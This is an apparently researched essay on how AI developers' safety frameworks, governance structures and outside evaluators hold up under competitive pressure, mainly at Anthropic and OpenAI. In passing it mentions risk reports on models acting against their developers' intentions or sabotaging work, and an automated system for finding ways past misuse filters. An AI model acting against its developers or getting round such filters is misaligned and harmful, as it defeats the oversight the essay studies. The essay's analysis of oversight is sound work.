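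Williams and Freund point out that the footnote had already made the old promise conditional, so the rewrite partly made an existing condition more visible. But it also changed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time, because uncertainty that used to leave the strong safeguards in place now leaves the weaker ones.

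Critics of Anthropic's rewrite can accept the argument about rivals and still ask why the company promised so little. Williams and Freund suggest two promises it could have made on its own: to maintain a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, and to require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would have set it back much against competitors. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

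These critics ended up more favourable than they began. Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in use, and its new Risk Reports cover models it uses internally, which no other leading developer reported on in a structured way. The loss of the pause commitment also troubled them less than it did other critics, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

The evaluator METR examined part of Anthropic's first risk report in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and thought that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In the second report, which ran to 186 pages, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's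 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The new reporting thus brought to light a lapse in one of the few safeguards that Anthropic still promises unconditionally.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since rapid progress could bring the other dangers sooner. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model would reach the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

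On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on judgements more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed the lower threshold and the duty to write the affirmative case, and kept only the upper threshold.

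Version 3.4 sets out two ways to meet the remaining threshold. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough to achieve this, because twice the input doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

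In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if progress only stays at its usual pace, even if AI has doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady trend gives little reason to expect that.

The new definition took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed the company's position as of 15 July. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold improvement in a year, and it is hard to believe that anyone can measure AI progress that precisely.

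METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk in July but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had now crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and hadn't seen the confidential evidence.

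On 10 November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. In October the company had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. By 2 November it had added that this had already happened.

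The declaration supports the argument about honesty. Anthropic no longer has to pause when it declares the threshold met, and it made the declaration based on a forecast, without waiting for test results that might have come too late. But the declaration also requires less of the company than it once would have. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already built one of the planned measures by 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. This was an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, and it had to match or beat everything that participants in the company's reward programme could find.

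Anthropic has said that its research as a whole has met the threshold but that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model at the time, probably hasn't. It isn't clear whether this makes an external review compulsory. A review is required when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold, so a strict reader could say that no model has triggered the requirement. Anthropic says it is still working out the implications.

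Anthropic had already voluntarily let METR examine its research, but the public can't check much of the result. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

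OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the model's risk medium or lower with safeguards in place. A rewrite in April 2025 kept two capability levels. Models at the "High" level need safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level also need them during development.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the other developer. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This last condition is the weakest, since a company in a hurry can nearly always argue that one more model adds little risk. The promise to announce the change is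 more useful, because outsiders would notice if OpenAI broke it.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the framework required at that level to guard against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation. Its reply would be more convincing if it could produce a record showing that it interpreted the rule this way before the model existed.

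In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind described the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies did the same. That spring, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, which Google denied.

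Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but didn't produce one until August. Unlike most developers, xAI included numerical limits. One required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Such a limit is easy to check, but the developer chooses the number and can set it high enough to pass a model that often lies.

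### What studies of the frameworks have measured

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. They listed in detail the actions that would count as keeping each commitment, then looked for public evidence of them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it didn't disclose its security measures, possibly for good reason.

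*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a stated level of capability at which development would pause. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, so pause levels were already missing from nearly all the frameworks when Anthropic's, the best known, still implied a promise to pause.

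The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices more broadly. In its Winter 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

None of these scores measures whether a framework changed what a company did. A developer could score well by writing down precautions it would have taken anyway. Better evidence would be a case in which a company took a burdensome precaution it would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters may be an example, but only Anthropic's own account links them to the policy.

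### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, its chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

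Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Amodei presented these as voluntary steps. They show that a company can hold back even when no rule requires it, and they count against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise because it never meant to slow down. But they reflect only one chief executive's judgement in one month.

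The six-week training delay probably has little direct effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is much shorter than the delay because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

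The 14-day wait might do more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to consider delayed it by 126 days. During the waits, researchers in the model kept using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days absurdly short. Häggström supposed that it would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

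These estimates depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which nobody knows well. They also measure only time, and six weeks of better security could prevent a theft even if it barely changed when any capability arrived. Lifland welcomed the announcement as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

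Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could settle the question sooner by comparing the delay with the training schedule as it stood in October.

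The company's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading also reflects a lot of other news.

### How to tell learning from erosion

For five of Anthropic's changes, the table shows whether the company published its reasons, whether it acted before or after the old rule began to constrain it, and what replaced that rule.

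| Anthropic's change | Published reasons? | Timing | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to self-copy no longer triggers stricter safeguards (October 2024) | Yes | Before Anthropic reported that any model had this ability | More testing and faster preparation of safeguards |
| ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Yes | Eight days before ASL-3 took effect | None named |
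| Lower threshold for automated research removed (February 2026) | In general terms, as part of the rewrite | Two weeks after Anthropic said it was getting hard to rule out | Regular Risk Reports |
| Implied promise to pause removed (February 2026) | Yes, at length | Before Anthropic said that any model needed the higher safeguards | Risk Reports, public goals and conditional promises |
| References to radiological, nuclear and cyber risks removed (February 2026) | No, according to Williams and Freund | Unclear | None in the policy |

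Anthropic does well at publishing reasons for its revisions, better than a company trying to hide a retreat would. But reasons are easy to write, and a company can find good ones for a change it wanted anyway. Anthropic gave no explanation for cyber risks, which is more noticeable because it usually gives one. It may have said nothing because cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, only something the company was assessing.

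The timing of a revision is harder to manipulate, and the changes to insider security and the lower research threshold look worst by this measure. Timing isn't conclusive evidence, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it. A company that wants the benefit of the doubt could review each threshold while its models are still well short of it, then leave it unchanged until after the next decision.

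Replacing the pause with Risk Reports is the change that matters most for safety. The original pause would have kept a dangerous model from being trained or released, whereas a Risk Report discloses the danger and leaves someone else to act on it. If the board, employees or a government respond to a bad report by holding the model back, the new arrangement could work about as well as the old one. If they read it and do nothing, the model can still be trained and released.

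In November, Anthropic delayed training because it decided its security and alignment weren't good enough to start. Its framework doesn't yet cover this delay. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the current version was still 3.4, from July. Amodei wrote that the company hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. If it writes down the standard it used in November, a safety researcher could hold the company to it before the next model.

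## Boards, trusts and charters that are meant to outlast investor pressure

As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei could delay its next model, but a successor might decide differently. Boards and trusts exist partly to replace a chief executive who abandons the company's purpose, or to protect one whom investors want to remove for being too cautious.

These boards and trusts get their power from a company's founding documents. A US company files a charter, also called a certificate of incorporation, with the state where it is registered. The charter determines who may appoint or remove directors and who may veto major decisions. Changing it normally takes a shareholder vote, and its drafters can make changes harder by requiring a supermajority, such as three-quarters of the votes, or the consent of the people who would lose power.

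Investors, suppliers and employees also have practical power that no charter removes. Investors without votes can refuse to pay for next year's computing, suppliers can offer their chips to a rival, and employees can resign together. A board can legally overrule all of them, but it then has to run the company without whatever money, chips or staff they withdraw.

### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

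OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Co-founder Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Training large models soon cost far more than donors were giving.

In 2019 OpenAI gave up its original rule against private profit and created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

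On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to remove him, and no court reversed the decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

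OpenAI's directors used their right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the dismissal last. Greif and Laitin would call this arrangement self-undermining, because each successful year made the board's main power harder to use. Under nonprofit control, OpenAI had grown valuable enough to give its staff large shareholdings and to attract a partner that could hire them all.

The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman is weaker evidence about safety arrangements than people often assume. The directors gave staff almost no explanation, and more employees might have supported them if they had published their evidence. A law firm later found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. According to OpenAI's summary of the firm's review, the dispute resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety.

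In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Investors had pressed for a simpler structure. SoftBank, for example, could cut a planned investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, can sue to protect charitable assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

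The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal, on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
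- The foundation's safety committee can order precautions, including stopping a release.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, though the chair may observe its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general about significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's restructuring removed the profit cap but kept nonprofit control, which public officials had insisted on. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, and people who have already approved a release for the company are unlikely to stop it when they meet as the foundation's board. The foundation's money also depends heavily on OpenAI's share price. The attorneys general have neither problem, but they had the most leverage before they approved the deal.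 To enforce its conditions now, they would probably have to sue a much richer company.

Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman of turning the charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that he wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit company, remove both men, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the foundation up to $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding.

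The jury considered only the time limit, not the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

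The verdict left the 2025 structure in place but did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. It also shows that a promise in a founding document can be enforced only if someone entitled to enforce it sues in time. Few people outside OpenAI could afford such a case. Musk could, but he also owned a competitor.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders put their safeguards in place much earlier in the company's growth. It announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, when it was worth a few billion dollars. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose more of its directors over time until they had selected a majority. The listing in November 2026 added a second layer of control, held by the seven co-founders. The table combines information from the registration statement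 Anthropic filed in October with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Holder | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No vote on general shareholder matters, and no expiry date |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in it for 90 days |
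| Other employees (Class E) | A vote on a few matters | No financial value |
| The public and other Class A holders | One vote per share | Never more than 49.9% of the vote in total while the founders' share exists |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google (mostly Class N) | None, except where the law requires a vote | Shares usually gain a vote when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them |

The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and issuing more shares can't dilute that. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast those votes, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Ordinarily, then, public investors could decide a question only when the founders were divided on it.

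Anthropic has also planned for the end of the founders' special share. The directors will then divide into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which cites Reuters. This makes it harder for a new owner to replace the board quickly. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

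### How the trust can lose its power

The designers of Anthropic's trust gave shareholders a way to overrule it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they explained that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers, as a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The required majority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and the company's technology became more powerful. They said the company saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

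As a failsafe, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could remove its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders couldn't judge this arrangement without knowing how large the majority had to be. If a few big investors held enough shares, they could remove the trust whenever it became inconvenient. The trust's designers had also said that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. These are largely the people the trust is supposed to restrain, and they would have little reason to complain if the trustees did nothing.

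Anthropic's charter seemed to give the trust more protection. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the version in force just before the listing barred anyone from converting the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Any way of overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. On 22 October, four days before the public filing, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

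Mowshowitz reads the full filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had already reported plans for an employee share class that would break ties on some corporate issues.

This protects the trust from outside investors acting alone, but not from people inside the company. At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board only because they could threaten to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, and many own shares that a long delay could make less valuable. They might still support the trustees, since many joined because of Anthropic's reputation for caution. Because employees can vote, the company's governance depends partly on their views, and so on whom it hires.

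### If investors want a release that the trustees oppose

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that can do most of a virologist's work, and a rival will release something similar within a month. Anthropic's filters catch most dangerous requests, but outside testers keep finding ways around them. Large shareholders want the model released now, but the trustees think the filters aren't ready.

The shareholders can't order a release. Even if every public investor voted together, the founders' 50.1% would defeat them. The investors could sue, because Delaware law lets anyone holding $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation challenge how its directors balance profit against other interests. But courts seldom second-guess a decision if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest. Members of the public can't bring such a case, even if they would be the victims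 of an attack.

The trustees can't order a delay either. The filing gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can give advice and call for an outside review of the risk report. Otherwise, they must work through the directors they elect, who can replace the chief executive or tell management to wait. Those directors must use their own judgement, so the trustees may first have to persuade them, or remove them and find replacements, while the rival's release gets closer.

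The trust's right to choose most of the board might not be enough to win a vote if one of its seats is empty, even if the charter stays the same. In early October, the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats had been empty since May. If the three remaining trust-elected directors had opposed a release and the other three directors had supported it, the vote would have been tied. According to loops, the chief executive could then have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

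If the trustees have filled the seat and their four directors vote to delay the release, the outcome depends mainly on the founders. If the founders accept the decision, investors can only sell their shares or refuse to buy more, and Anthropic has enough cash to operate for some time without new investment. If the founders want the release, they can ask employees to help them overrule the trust. The trustees could respond by resigning and publishing their reasons, which might alarm customers and regulators but wouldn't stop the release.

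Suppliers would have less immediate influence than Microsoft had over OpenAI. Anthropic's long computing contracts probably bind both sides, so a supplier couldn't withdraw capacity just because it disliked a delay. But it could be less generous the next time Anthropic needed more capacity, which would matter most if the company was already falling behind.

### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations have controlled many European companies for decades, including the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the German optics company Zeiss. Investors cannot buy out such a foundation, which has no shareholders of its own. It usually holds most of the votes in the company and must follow a purpose its founder set, which often includes the company's long-term survival.

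Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with other Danish firms. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for the others. They also found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less and changed managers less often.

The survival figures probably overstate the effect of foundation ownership, because founders tend to hand over companies that have already done well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are sturdy, with an 80% chance of lasting 40 years, and the other 900 are fragile, with a 2% chance. About 10% of all the firms will survive. If three-quarters of the firms that founders give to foundations are sturdy, about 60% of the foundation-owned firms will survive. These percentages match the Danish comparison, even though ownership has no effect on survival in this example.

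A company can also survive without keeping its original standards. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about three-quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk, forced out the chair and six other directors after the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes to the board. It had no outside shareholders to satisfy, but it still reacted to falling sales and a falling share price, partly because its own wealth depended on them. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar financial interest, but Anthropic's trustees don't, which should make it easier for them to accept a costly delay.

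### DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

DeepMind's founders tried to secure independence after selling the company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021.

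By then DeepMind had little to bargain with. It depended on Google's money and computers, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt in 2019. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology and probably much of the staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and in 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The founders had their best chance to get binding terms before the sale, when they could still refuse it.

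When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the binding sale agreement created an independent board to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations. The board chose most of its own successors, and Unilever couldn't simply abolish it.

Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's mostly worked together for about two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued the sales. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal, and the parties settled on confidential terms. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza, and later alleged that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's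 chief executive without properly consulting the board.

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum. The same month, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms. The limit made the independent board's chair, who was the board's most persistent critic of the parent company, ineligible to continue. Magnum presented its changes as an improvement, and term limits are common in good corporate governance.

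The Ben & Jerry's board lasted longer than most AI companies have existed, and its contract gave it the right to go to court. But it had authority only over the mission, while Unilever controlled the money, the managers and the assets, so Unilever could sell the disputed business without first settling the dispute. An AI company's safety board would have the same weakness if management could move a model to a partner or subsidiary outside the board's authority. Anthropic has partly addressed this. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier version that gave the trust five days' notice before a sale of shares carrying at least half the votes, which is enough time to object but perhaps not to replace a director.

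### Does entrenched control protect bad judgement?

A structure that stops investors from removing cautious leaders also stops them from removing reckless or incompetent ones. For decades, investors have objected to special founder shares for this reason, and the problem grows as founders sell or give away their stakes.

Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million shares. According to Lichtenberg's figures, 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together the founders own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. If they then made a decision that cost shareholders $100 billion, they would lose about $2 billion. The smaller stake would reduce the money they lose by delaying a dangerous model, but also the money they lose by persisting with a bad plan.

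Supporters of founder control can point to good returns. Shares in technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the gap may exist because investors accept unequal votes only from unusually promising companies, and three years is too short to show what happens when a founder's judgement declines. Share returns also don't measure harm to people who own no shares.

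A better defence is that shareholder control would probably be worse for safety. Most shareholders of a listed AI company know little about its models and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If they could replace the board after two disappointing quarters, a chief executive would find it hard to justify even a six-week delay. Defenders of Anthropic's structure can add that the founders' control eventually ends and that a separate trust elects most of the directors in the meantime.

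This reply works well against investors who want power for themselves, but less well against critics who worry about the founders. The trust is the main internal check on the founders, who can overrule it with employees' help. The founders also influence the board's other work. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee, and KSL reports that its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee.

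The trustees' expertise matters too. In October the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the US government. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds may be very good at noticing when a chief executive is misleading them, but to judge whether a biological weapons filter is good enough, they would need technical advice from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive.

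Anthropic could strengthen the trust without giving investors more power. It could set a deadline for filling the trust's board seats, pay for technical staff who answer only to the trustees, and require a waiting period before any vote to overrule them. If the trustees had to publish their objections during that period, employees could read them before voting.

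## Outside evaluators and how they keep or lose independence

Trustees or directors can ask someone outside the company whether a safety filter works. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. Their independence has several parts, and each can weaken without the others.

| Part of independence | Strong version | How it can weaken over time |
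|---|---|---|
| Selection | Someone other than the company chooses the evaluator | The company learns which evaluators are agreeable and invites them back |
| Payment | The money comes from a fund the company doesn't control | The evaluator hires staff in expectation of more work and can't afford to lose the client |
| Access | The evaluator sees whatever it asks for | The company builds systems the agreement doesn't cover, or refuses requests until the evaluator stops making them |
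| Publication | The evaluator publishes without permission | The company redacts more, and the evaluator starts writing drafts that will pass |
| Power to stop a release | The release waits until the company has answered the objection | The evaluator hands approvals back to the company to save time |
| Rotation | Staff leave on a fixed date and can't join the company soon afterwards | Experienced staff become hard to replace, so they stay or the company hires them |

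An evaluator that depends on repeat work has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose a client pays it $1 million a year and has a 50% chance of switching to another evaluator after a critical report. If the evaluator gives each year's income 0.9 times the weight of the year before, a critical report costs it 0.5 × $1 million × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $4.5 million in expected fees. If a third party assigns the work at random, a critical report costs the evaluator no future fees. An evaluator that takes no fee can feel the same pressure if it needs the company's permission to study unreleased models.

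### An experiment with pollution auditors

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010 the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For these plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

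Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters cut the most.

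Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them than on their own clients. So the difference came from the system, not from more honest auditors working under the new one.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Repeat measurements can be a strong deterrent even when they are fairly rare. If technicians recheck one reading in five, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of being caught. A technician can measure smoke again in an hour, but rechecking an AI evaluator's judgement might take weeks and require a second set of security clearances.

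In a separate experiment, the same four researchers helped the regulator more than double its inspections of some plants. Inspectors cited more violations but were no more likely to impose costly penalties, and average pollution didn't fall significantly. More inspections of an AI company might likewise change little if nobody acts on the findings.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. No AI developer has given up the choice of its evaluators in this way.

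### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these employees, and they reported to it. In 2005 it created a system in which the manufacturer selects and manages them, and Boeing moved to this system in 2009. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 people doing this work, overseen by an FAA office of about 45.

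Delegation also grew while the FAA was certifying a single aircraft, the 737 MAX. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. People usually delegate more work because earlier work went well, which is also how false assurance from past success develops.

Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* explains, modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and could spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training, according to the House transportation committee's final report in September 2020.

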